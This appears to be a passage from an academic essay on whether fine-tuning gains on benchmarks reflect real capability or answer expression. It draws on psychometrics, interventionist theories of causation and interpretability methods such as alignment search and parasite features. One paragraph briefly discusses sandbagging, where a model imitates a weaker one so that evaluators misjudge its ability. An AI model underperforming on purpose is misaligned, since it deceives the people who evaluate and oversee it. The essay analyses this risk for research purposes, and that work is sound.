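In some trials, the effect was nearly the same across items. For example, a policy of mask-wearing had a similar effect on each symptom of COVID-19, as we would expect if masks reduce symptoms by preventing infection. In a vocabulary trial, the effects differed widely between words, and the effect on one word was far larger than on the rest. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the lessons may have emphasised some of the tested words more than others.

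A treatment may affect some test items more than others for several reasons. A course on fractions may improve only the fraction items on a general mathematics test. Lessons in eliminating wrong options can make multiple-choice items easier without helping on open questions. Gilbert and colleagues therefore treat uneven effects as possible evidence of what the treatment changed, rather than as a defect in the test. They cite research in which common antidepressants had more effect on questions about mood than on questions about physical symptoms such as loss of appetite.

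Unevenness also makes the average effect less certain. If the effects vary between items with a standard deviation s, a test with I items has a standard error of

SE = √(V + s² / I)

V is the squared standard error calculated by assuming that all items respond equally. In the most extreme trial, allowing for unequal effects made the standard error about four times as large. Adding people reduces V but does not change the other term.

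The same applies to a language model that answers each item many times. With s = 0.52, the spread between items alone contributes a standard error of about 0.095 on a competition with 30 problems, but only 0.014 on the 1,319 items of GSM8K. Someone who cares only about those 30 problems can ignore this error, but it matters for claims about similar problems in general.

Repairing an extractor is not the only change that can produce the largest gains on easy items. The correlation between an item's easiness and the effect on it ranged from almost −1 to almost +1 across the datasets. A programme in Ghana helped most with the easiest items on all three of its tests, while an American reading programme helped more with the harder ones. If a model's gains are largest on easy items, the cause might be a repaired extractor, guessing or training in basic skills. Researchers need other evidence, such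 as the saved outputs, to tell which.

Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024) prove in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* that a treatment that helps weaker pupils most can produce the same total scores as one that helps every pupil equally but works best on easy items. In a reading trial with second-grade pupils, an apparent difference between stronger and weaker pupils turned out to come from the items. A fine-tuning method that seems to help small models more than large ones could be a similar case, because small models get a larger share of their marks from easy items. To find out, researchers would need the result for each item, not only total scores.

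### Rising IQ scores

Psychologists have faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. People may have become more intelligent, or something else may have raised their scores.

The two explanations make different predictions about subtests, the separate parts of an intelligence test. A fuller version of the factor model gives each subtest an intercept τᵢ, the expected score of someone whose η is zero:

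Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of the attribute have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to. If both generations have the same loadings and intercepts, any differences between their average scores must come from η and be proportional to the loadings.

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, explain why researchers must test whether intercepts are equal, as well as loadings. Many researchers have believed that equal loadings are enough. Suppose schools start to teach a certain kind of puzzle, and everyone in the younger generation gains 3 points on that subtest. The loading stays the same, because more intelligent people still outscore others by the same margin. But the intercept rises, so a younger person now scores 3 points higher than an equally intelligent older person.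 A model that learns to tidy its answers could gain a similar fixed bonus on every test with a strict answer extractor.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five sets of data. Three were new:

- the Dutch version of a standard test for adults, from 1967 to 1999
- a Dutch test of separate aptitudes, from 1984 to 1995
- a Dutch intelligence test for children, from 1982 to 1993

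The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Measurement invariance did not hold between generations. Some subtests, though not all, favoured one generation over another even when both had equal levels of the attributes the tests were meant to measure. The gains therefore can't be due to those attributes alone.

A cruder check is to correlate the gains with the loadings. If a rise in general intelligence explained all the gains, the subtests that depend on it most should have gained the most, and the correlation should be close to +1. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite a meta-analysis of more than 17,000 people in which the correlation was −0.38, so subtests with higher loadings tended to gain less. A positive correlation would have been less informative, because gains can correlate perfectly with loadings without being proportional to them. For example, gains of 0.50, 0.40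 and 0.30 correlate perfectly with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but the ratios of gain to loading are 0.63, 0.67 and 0.75.

The younger generations may still have become much better at certain kinds of reasoning, which a rise in one general attribute would not capture. Similarly, a language model can fail the proportionality check because its training improved a real but narrow skill.

### When the check gives the wrong answer

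Teaching a model to carry digits could produce exactly B's gains of 0.40, 0.10 and 0. This could happen if all three tests measure arithmetic, but test 1 needs a lot of carrying, test 2 a little and test 3 none. The check would rightly reject a half-unit rise in general arithmetic ability, but the training would still have changed the model's capability, not only how the model expresses it.

A change in how a capability is expressed can also pass this check. Suppose the tests with higher loadings have problems that take more steps. A model that starts writing out its steps by default will improve most on those tests, with gains of perhaps 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 from the highest loading to the lowest, even if it could always solve the problems that way when asked. Sandbagging could be even harder to detect. If developers trained a model to imitate a weaker one convincingly, its drops in score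 would match those of a model with less ability, and restoring its performance would look like a gain in capability.

Researchers can handle some of these cases by adding a second attribute to the model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that the approach extends to several attributes and still has testable consequences if there are more tests than attributes. Suppose test 1 also has a loading of 0.5 on following a format, and the other two tests accept any format. Gains of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 fail the check for arithmetic alone, but they fit a rise of 0.5 in arithmetic and 0.2 in format-following, because the predicted gain on test 1 is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. But each added attribute makes the model easier to fit, and with three attributes and three tests almost any gains would fit.

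The loadings may be wrong for this check. Researchers usually estimate them from the scores of many different models, and the main factor in those scores may just be the stand-in for model size that Kearns warns about. Large models are better than small ones at both arithmetic and geography, so tests of the two subjects could each have a loading of 0.8 on this factor. But training one model in arithmetic would not teach it geography. Its gains would fail the check, but only because the loadings describe differences between models rather than changes within one.

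Loadings can also go out of date. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that when a treatment acts directly on some measures, it can change how all the measures correlate once it becomes common. If most developers started training their models to box answers, scores on tests that require boxes would depend less on which models had learned the format. Loadings estimated before that change would no longer apply.

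### Finding enough cases

The canvassing trial had 1,578 participants, but a fine-tuning experiment may have just one model before training and one after. Researchers can get more data by running each model repeatedly, repeating the training, or saving copies of the model as it trains.

Running a model many times on the same item gives a better estimate of its success rate, but comparing effects across items takes a fairly large number of attempts. In the extractor example, the log-odds rose by 1.25 on the easiest item and 0.65 on the hardest, a difference of 0.60. With 100 attempts at each item before the repair and 100 new ones after it, the standard error of that difference is about 0.46, so random variation could easily obscure the difference. With 1,000 attempts each time, the standard error is about 0.15. Combining many items of similar difficulty would reduce it in much the same way.

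However, repeated attempts can't be used to estimate the loadings. The model has the same level of the attribute in every attempt, so a lucky result on one test doesn't predict the result on the next, and the covariances between tests are zero apart from chance. Repeated attempts also show only what happened to this model, not what the training method usually does.

Repeating the training addresses both problems. Researchers can train 30 copies of a model on multiplication and 30 on placebo material, each with a different random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Each copy then serves as one participant in a trial, and differences between copies within a group show how scores on the tests vary together. Because all the copies start from the same model, the result may not hold for other models.

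If the copies hardly differ in arithmetic, their covariances will be too small to give reliable loadings. Training some copies for longer would widen the differences, but it could also make their answers tidier. The loadings would then reflect a mixture of arithmetic and tidiness, and gains with the same mixture would pass. It would be safer to estimate the loadings from copies that have practised different amounts of arithmetic but have practised the answer format equally.

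Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are useful for the test that needs several levels of treatment. They take almost no extra work to produce, and they can show whether the proportions of the gains change as training continues. But 20 checkpoints from one run aren't independent cases, because each starts from the weights of the one before, and a chance event early in the run can affect all the later ones. The usual formulas for statistical significance assume independent cases, so researchers should repeat the whole run with different seeds and compare the runs.

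## Modularity in the interventionist theory of causation

Uneven gains across tests can show that training did more than improve a model's arithmetic, but not whether any training could improve arithmetic without changing anything else. Test realists need this to be possible at least in principle, because they claim that scores would change if the capability changed. Such claims rest on modularity, the assumption that one causal relation in a system can change while the others stay the same.

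### Replacing one equation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this idea an exact form. As *Causation and Manipulability* explains, he describes a causal system with a set of equations, one for each variable:

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the equations include, and Uᵢ for all the causes they leave out. Each equation describes one mechanism. To intervene on Xᵢ, we replace its equation with Xᵢ = x and leave every other equation unchanged. The system is modular if we can do this to each equation separately.

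An example shows why this matters for tests. Let T be the amount of arithmetic training, C the capability and S the score:

C = aT + U

S = bT + kC + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

S = (b + ka)T + (kU + V)

We could keep the first equation and replace the second with this third one. Both pairs of equations fit any observations of T, C and S equally well, but in the new pair the capability is no longer a cause of the score. If a = 2, b = 1 and k = 3, an extra unit of training adds 7 to the score under either pair. The pairs differ only in what would happen if someone deleted the equation for C and set the capability one unit higher without any more training. The score would rise by 3 under the original pair and stay the same under the new one. The claim that a capability affects a score is therefore a claim about what would happen if one equation changed by itself.

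### Machines whose laws share parts

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that modularity is part of what makes mechanisms distinct. If nothing could disrupt one mechanism without disrupting another, even in principle, we would have no good reason to count them as two. They also connect modularity with the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. We can use the equation for the score to predict what would follow from setting the capability only if doing so doesn't alter that equation.

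Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, objects that many ordinary machines aren't modular. In a toaster, a lever moves the rack and breaks the circuit. Bolts attach the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is working properly. She adds that universal modularity would make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. Under that requirement, if engineers sealed a device so that no one could affect one step without affecting them all, we would have to say that its steps don't cause one another.

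Her example of a carburetor, which mixes fuel with air for an engine, is closer to a neural network. Cartwright, in *Causation*, describes part of it with laws like these:

airflow = g(air pressure; β)

fuel leaving the tube = h(fuel in the tube, air pressure; γ)

air pressure = j(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

The numbers β, γ and σ all depend on the shape of the chamber, so an engineer who reshapes it to change one law changes the others too. For example, widening the narrow part of the chamber should let more fuel through, but it also affects the drop in air pressure that sucks the fuel in, so the engine may get less fuel. Engineers deliberately use one part for several relations, because a separate part for each would waste space and material.

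Daniel Hausman argued that two effects rarely have all their causes in common. For instance, something could jam the toaster's rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright answers that disturbances often just break the relation between a cause and its effect, whereas a useful intervention must be able to set the effect to any value in its range.

Woodward answers that an intervention need not be physically possible. Any process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed. This resolves the case of the sealed bomb, because we can work out what would happen if one part stopped, even though nobody can reach it.

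It also suggests a partial answer to the carburetor example. Someone could intervene on the airflow by blowing air in with a separate pump, which would override the airflow equation without changing the shape of the chamber. Engineers may therefore be able to set one variable at a time even if they can't redesign one law at a time. Cartwright could reply that a carburetor with an extra pump is a different machine, much as she treats the bolts as part of what makes the toaster the machine it is.

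Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accept that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument and restate it. Much of the dispute concerns their attempt to derive the causal Markov condition from modularity. According to this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argues that the derivation is invalid and that its conclusion is weaker than the condition. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, argues that the standard account of what makes structural equations correct has trouble guaranteeing that anyone could manipulate them independently. It seems safest to establish modularity separately for each system.

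### Two functions of the same weights

A language model's weights play the same role as the shape of the carburetor's chamber. As before, the score is c × m, where c is the share of items the model can solve and m the share of those that earn a mark. Both depend on w, the list of weights:

c = C(w)

m = M(w)

An intervention on the capability would replace only the first equation. If c is 0.60 and m is 0.50, the model scores 30%, and setting c to 0.80 would raise the score to 40%. But training changes w, which appears in the equations for both c and m, so m may not stay at 0.50. If the new weights make c 0.80 and m 0.75, the model scores 60%.

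This doesn't mean that a separate change is impossible. For a small change δ in the weights,

change in c ≈ ∇C · δ

change in m ≈ ∇M · δ

The gradient ∇C lists how fast c changes with each weight, and ∇M does the same for m. To a first approximation, a change δ in the weights leaves expression the same if ∇M · δ = 0, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is one condition on billions of numbers, so many changes satisfy it. Unless ∇C is an exact multiple of ∇M, some of them will also improve the capability.

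Training has no reason to choose one of those changes. Suppose it moves the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest, with a small step size η. Then

δ = η(m∇C + c∇M)

change in m ≈ η(m ∇C · ∇M + c ∇M · ∇M)

Even if capability and expression depended on entirely different weights, which would make ∇C · ∇M zero, the last term would still be positive. With c = 0.60, m = 0.50 and gradients of length 1, training on the score would raise arithmetic capability by 0.5η and expression by 0.6η, although some other change to the weights could have raised arithmetic capability alone.

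Fine-tuning usually raises the probability of particular answers or rewards good ones. Those answers have both content and layout, so fine-tuning can change both the capability and its expression. Researchers can reduce this problem by first training the model on the format until its formatting stops improving. At that point no small change in the weights improves expression, so ∇M is close to zero and further training should mostly change the capability.

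### Interventions on psychological states

Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions in psychology are likely to be both fat-handed and "soft". A soft intervention adds to the usual causes of a variable without overriding them. For example, if researchers give extra money to randomly chosen people, those people's incomes still depend on their jobs. Fine-tuning is also soft, since it builds on a model's pretraining. Eronen thinks that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both soft and fat-handed.

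Eronen thinks poor measurement makes this problem worse by hiding how fat-handed an intervention was. Suppose a therapy reduces worry and also improves sleep by 5 points on some scale. If the standard error is 4 points, the improvement in sleep will often not be statistically significant, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the therapy affected only worry. Similarly, a crude measure of answer format could make fat-handed training look as if it changed only arithmetic.

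Eronen also argues that psychologists can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, and that results for groups don't show what causes what in an individual. A treatment could raise a group's average while leaving some members worse off. Comparing trained and untrained copies of one language model largely avoids this problem.

Eronen is more optimistic in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, which treats experiments on misinformation as interventions on particular beliefs. In one kind of experiment, people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told that the hat was red. Many then report a red hat. With proper random assignment, we can be fairly confident that the misinformation changed the reports. But it may not have changed the belief, since a witness could remember a black hat and say "red" to avoid contradicting the experimenter.

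Cartwright points out that random assignment balances other causes between the groups but doesn't separate the different routes by which a treatment produces its effect. She also notes that doctors rarely look for a way to give a drug without any placebo effect. They use a placebo group instead, so they can subtract the effect the treatment has by other routes, which need not be zero.

The same subtraction works with a placebo copy of a model, but it measures the gain from better arithmetic in a model that already writes tidier answers. In the example with two functions of the weights, a placebo copy with c = 0.60 and m = 0.75 would score 45%, which is 15 points below the fully trained copy's 60%. Setting c to 0.80 in the original model would have added only 10 points.

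Campbell raises a different concern in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*. Interventionism requires an intervention to be "surgical", overriding the usual causes of what it changes. People normally form intentions by weighing their reasons. A surgical intervention on an intention would set it regardless of those reasons, suspending the person's rational control. An experiment that did this might show how people act on implanted intentions but not how they act on intentions they form themselves. Campbell concludes that interventionism needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

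In *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Kaiserman (2018) agrees that there is a problem but argues that it also arises outside psychology. He proposes replacing the surgical requirement with a weaker one that serves the same purpose. A version of the problem could arise in a neural network even if nothing in it resembles rational control. If researchers overwrite the network's activity halfway through a calculation, they may put it in a state it would never reach by itself, and they may learn little from what it does next about how it normally calculates.

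### What a capability is made of

The pump can override the carburetor's airflow because the chamber's shape causes the airflow but doesn't constitute it. A model's arithmetic ability consists of facts about what a network with its weights would do under stated conditions, so it isn't a separate effect of the weights. Philosophers say that such a capability supervenes on the weights, meaning that it can't change unless the weights do. Many changes to the weights, however, would leave the model's arithmetic ability unchanged.

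This is a problem for Woodward's original conditions, which require an intervention to leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged. The weights are one cause of the score, and nobody can change the capability without changing the weights. Taken literally, the conditions would rule out every intervention on a capability, so no capability could cause a score.

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter examine a similar problem with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches them. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and then their tissue collapses. These events make up the folding rather than cause it. A touch therefore can't be a surgical intervention on the folding, because it always changes the cells too, and not by way of the folding.

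Woodward amended his conditions in 2011 to allow for such cases. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's reconstruction, there are two main changes:

- An intervention on X may affect Y by a path that avoids X, as long as the path goes through something related to X by supervenience.
- When researchers test whether X causes Y, they need not hold fixed the variables related to X or Y by supervenience.

The weights can then change along with the capability, and the capability can still count as a cause of the score.

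For benchmarks, this exemption should cover only what the arithmetic ability consists of, and researchers should still have to hold expression fixed. Expression also depends on the weights, so if the exemption covered everything the weights do, a higher score from tidier answers could count as an effect of arithmetic ability. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, likewise look for a weaker kind of intervention for cases where no fully surgical one exists.

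Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that Woodward's amendment has another problem. Experimenters can change the mimosa's cells by making its leaves fold, and change the folding by interfering with the cells. Under the amended conditions, the folding and the cell changes would therefore cause each other, even though the folding consists of the cell changes. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose adding the requirement that X causes Y only if some intervention on X changes Y at a strictly later time. The folding and the cell changes overlap in time, so neither counts as a cause of the other. Capability and score meet the requirement, because a model has the capability before it answers the questions.

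If touching the plant always changes both the leaves and the cells, we also can't tell from the correlations whether the folding consists of the cell changes or the touch causes the two separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for more ways to make the leaves fold. If every one of them also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the folding consists of the cell changes, because otherwise researchers should eventually find a way to change the leaves alone. This conclusion is always open to revision, since the next method could be an exception.

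A similar search could help when it is unclear whether a change affects a model's capability or how that capability is expressed. Suppose that ten ways of improving a model's multiplication all make it write longer solutions. Each method may happen to have both effects, or writing out the steps may be part of the model's ability to multiply. A method that made the model's immediate answers correct would show that it can multiply without the longer solutions.

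### Stability over a stated range

Strict modularity requires every other relation to stay exactly the same. Researchers often need only that the other relations stay nearly the same over the range of changes they are studying. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under such changes, and the range can be wide or narrow. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe discusses a case in which the connection between a woman's genes and her illiteracy would disappear if one background condition were different. He suggests that this makes people reluctant to call her genes the cause.

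We can put a number on how much stability a benchmark experiment needs. Suppose that c starts at 0.60 and m at 0.50, and that training raises the score from 30% to 40%. If researchers know that m rose by no more than 0.02, expression alone could have added at most

0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012

or 1.2 points. Most of the 10-point gain must then have come through the capability, even if the training was slightly fat-handed. If m could have risen by 0.15, expression alone could have added 9 points, and the experiment would say very little about whether arithmetic affects the score.

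To estimate the change in m, researchers can use problems that the model could already solve reliably, such as one-digit sums, and mark them the same way as the benchmark. If the model earned marks on half of them both before and after training, its expression probably changed little. A precise estimate requires many problems. With 1,000 different sums before training and 1,000 after, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 4 points, and with 10,000 each time it is about 1.4 points. One-digit sums would also miss a change that affects only long solutions, such as how often the length limit cuts them off, so the set should include longer problems that the model could already solve.

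The result applies only to the range the researchers checked. Widening a carburetor's chamber slightly might leave the air pressure almost unchanged, while doubling its width would not. Likewise, training on 1,000 examples might leave a model's expression stable when training on 100,000 would not. m could also be steady under one prompt and extractor but not under another.

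## Whether distributed networks allow separate changes

Researchers can check whether a training run left a model's expression nearly unchanged, but if it didn't, they can't tell from that check whether another way of changing the capability would have affected expression less. That depends partly on how the network stores what it has learned. If arithmetic and answer format relied on different neurons, researchers could alter one group without altering the other, but trained networks seldom separate functions this way.

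### Overlapping directions

The activity of a neural network layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. We can treat this list as a position in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a distributed representation, a feature such as "this sum needs a carry" corresponds to a direction in that space. Each feature involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store features along directions nearly at right angles to each other. This allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with each other slightly.

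Suppose that a is the direction for carrying and f the direction for putting an answer in a box, each with length 1. To read off a feature, we multiply the activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. If researchers move the activity by 1 along a, the readings change by

change in carrying = a · a = 1

change in boxing = a · f = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The side effect on boxing is zero at 90°, 0.17 at 80° and 0.5 at 60°.

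Researchers who know both directions can avoid this side effect. At 60°, they can subtract the part of a that lies along f and move the activity along what remains:

u = a − 0.5f

Moving by u changes the carrying reading by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the boxing reading by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Moving by 1.33u therefore changes the carrying reading by 1 and does not change the boxing reading.

The trick can fail when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose the space has only two dimensions and a third feature lies at 120° to a and 60° to f. A move that left both f and the third feature unchanged would have to be at right angles to both, which is impossible in this space. Any change to carrying would affect at least one of the other two features.

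Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so most side effects should be small. Two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and later parts of the network may not respond to such a small change. Related features may overlap much more, so it may be harder to change one without affecting the others.

### Finding variables in a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model, such as a short algorithm, accurately describes a more complicated system. The basic test is to make corresponding changes in both and see whether they have the same effect. In a neural network, researchers usually do this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with the activity that another input produces, and let the run finish.

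Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold mixtures of the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and researchers try to change only the first input to 1 by copying activity from a run in which both inputs are 1.

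| | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| Inputs 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |
| Borrowing the first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | no |
| Borrowing the first coordinate after rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

Replacing the first neuron's value doesn't work, because that neuron doesn't represent the first input by itself. The network's weights only rotate the inputs by 20°, so if researchers rotate the activity back, each coordinate equals one input. They can then replace the first coordinate, reapply the original rotation, and get the right answer.

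Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, looks for such a rotation automatically. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts the rotation until replacements have the effects that the simple algorithm predicts. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements that have the predicted effect.

A small network received two pairs of objects and reported whether the pairs were either both matching or both mismatched. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. With the best rotation, replacing the results of the two pair comparisons had the predicted effect every time. A search through groups of individual neurons reached 60%, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. These figures come from the best of three runs and were measured on the examples used for the search, but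 the difference is large. The network had separate variables for the two comparisons, even though no separate groups of neurons contained them.

Researchers can mislabel a variable even when the result is perfect. They used the same method on a language model called BERT and found what looked like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model seems to have stored the two words together without computing at that point how they were related.

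### From variables to capabilities

A capability is closer to the mechanism that computes a variable than to the variable's value. If researchers set the variable "this sum needs a carry" to true during a calculation, they may change that one answer, but they don't make the model better at carrying.

The matching task shows what a separate change to a mechanism would look like. A circuit for this task could have one gate for each of the two pairs of objects and a third gate that compares their results. If the second gate is faulty and always outputs "match", the circuit is right only when the second pair does match. If the second pair matches on half the items, the circuit scores 50%. Repairing the gate raises the score to 100% and changes no other mechanism, so the repair is a clean intervention on the ability to compare the objects in the second pair.

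Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to separate changes in distributed networks. Ordinary interventions replace the whole mechanism behind a neuron, so they can't isolate a feature spread across several neurons that also carry other features. The extended theory allows operations that change a mechanism while keeping part of what it did. Some families of these operations are modular, which means roughly that researchers can perform one operation without disturbing the others.

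Overlapping storage therefore doesn't rule out separate changes in principle, but it makes them harder to find. Fine-tuning can also change how a network represents information, as the frozen-probe study found, so a direction that represented "carry" before training might represent something else afterwards. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) investigates which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a causal abstraction. It assumes that researchers already know the abstraction and which parts of the representation belong to each variable.

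### Flexible maps and rival explanations

A rotation is a restricted way of translating a network's activity into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such restrictions, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all information about the input, that for any output, each layer has a state that could produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

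The researchers also tested networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to" with the right name. Using a flexible nonlinear map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights. For a model with 410 million weights, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

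If researchers can find "the variable for arithmetic" in an untrained network, finding it in a trained one is no evidence that the trained one can do arithmetic. When Geiger and colleagues tried alignment search on random networks using only rotations, it couldn't produce the algorithm's behaviour in small networks, but it had some success when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

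In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic reading of the proof. It gives a method for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and the resulting manipulations are modular. They think this is enough to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But researchers usually also want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that were absent from the data used to fit the maps.

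This suggests that anyone who claims to have found a model's carrying mechanism should show that changing it has the expected effect with new numbers, wordings and answer formats. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. They also defend the focus on linear maps, noting in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

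Several explanations can fit a network even when researchers limit how they may map an explanation onto it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, was on. They found 85 parts of the network that each performed the task perfectly alone. They also tested two algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, while the other checks separately for "only A" and "only B". Both fitted the network's activity perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total across the two. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the same network can map onto the same simpler model in more than one way.

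We therefore can't say whether this small network has the ability to detect "only A" as a separate step. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think researchers should choose the decompositions that best support understanding, prediction and control. Test realists could accept this as long as the rival decompositions agree on how changing the capability would affect the score. If the decompositions disagree, it's unclear which change would count as changing the capability. This network has only six hidden neurons, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, but larger networks have many more parts to choose from.

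### Parasite features

Even nearly linear maps can create a connection that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a model that chooses between singular and plural verbs. Someone adds a neuron that outputs −1 if the sentence's subject is male and +1 if it is female, but connects its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before.

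Let g be the direction of the new neuron and n the direction that controls the verb. An alignment search might choose the direction halfway between them:

d = (g + n) / √2

Suppose two sentences differ only in the subject's gender. Replacing the male sentence's value along d with the female sentence's value raises it by √2. This moves the activity by 1 along g, which has no effect, and by 1 along n, which can make the verb plural. The researchers' replacement created this link between gender and the plural verb, although the experiment appears to show that the model uses gender to decide whether a verb is plural.

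Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one in a real model with a billion weights, where a replacement could make the model follow "the woman" with "are" and "the man" with "is". No competent English speaker follows that rule, so nobody would accept the result without question, but a parasite feature that matched a more plausible rule would be harder to recognise.

Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Researchers had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry but 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had not found such a variable, but Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map and found a direction that passed this test.

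The researchers then moved the model's activity around the plane that the map had picked out. One direction in the plane separated sums that needed a carry from sums that didn't, and moving the activity at right angles to it changed answers by 10. Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop was a little larger than is usual for random planes, so this plane may play a minor role. But the same kind of map could connect the carry signal to changes other than 10, which suggests that the map, and not the model, linked the carry to the answer.

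A direction in a model's activations that combined an arithmetic signal the model doesn't use with a signal for answer format would look like a way to control arithmetic. Steering the model along this direction could raise its benchmark score by improving only the format, and researchers might mistakenly conclude that the score depends on arithmetic ability.

### Removing and editing components

Removing part of a network to test whether the network needs it can give a misleading result when several parts do the same job. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner cite studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little effect on performance. Suppose that two components each detect 90% of the carries in addition problems and make independent mistakes. Together they detect 99%. Removing either one lowers the detection rate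 by only 9 percentage points, even though each can detect 90% of carries alone.

Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence of compensation, in which the remaining components change what they do after researchers remove one. Compensation is a direct failure of modularity, because altering one mechanism alters others. An unchanged benchmark score after a removal is therefore poor evidence that the benchmark fails to measure the capability, since the model may have kept the capability by using other components.

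Finding where a model stores a fact doesn't necessarily tell researchers where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) using causal tracing, which locates facts by damaging a model's activity and restoring parts of it. Knowing which layer seemed to hold a fact didn't help them choose which layer to edit. This may be because information passes through many layers, and a strong enough change at any of them can override it. If so, an edit can change a model's answer without changing what it originally stored, which would be a change in expression.

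Changes inside a network can also affect several behaviours at once. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compared each layer of a fine-tuned model with the same layer of the original. They treated the difference as a fine-tuning component, which they could make stronger or weaker while the model ran:

layer output = original component + s × fine-tuning component

Adjusting s, which scales the fine-tuning component, improved performance on some MMLU tasks by as much as 5%. Raising s by a quarter in one Llama 2 model also increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The component contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so it's not surprising that it affects both test performance and stated opinions. A direction that researchers choose for a single behaviour might be more selective, but if it overlaps with other features, strengthening it also increases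 the side effects.

A large enough push can also put the network in an unnatural state. Sutter and colleagues describe work that distinguishes harmless departures from normal activity, which don't affect the output, from harmful ones, which activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

An experiment can be valid even if it puts the model in an unusual state. To test whether a model uses a carry variable, researchers have to separate that variable from the digits that normally determine it. For example, they might run 27 + 64 with the variable set to "no carry". This combination is impossible in ordinary addition, but the hypothesis predicts what the model should do with it. The experiment is safer if each reading stays within its normal range, even if the combination is new. This precaution doesn't rule out parasite features, though, because their steering direction may be one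 that the model normally uses for other inputs.

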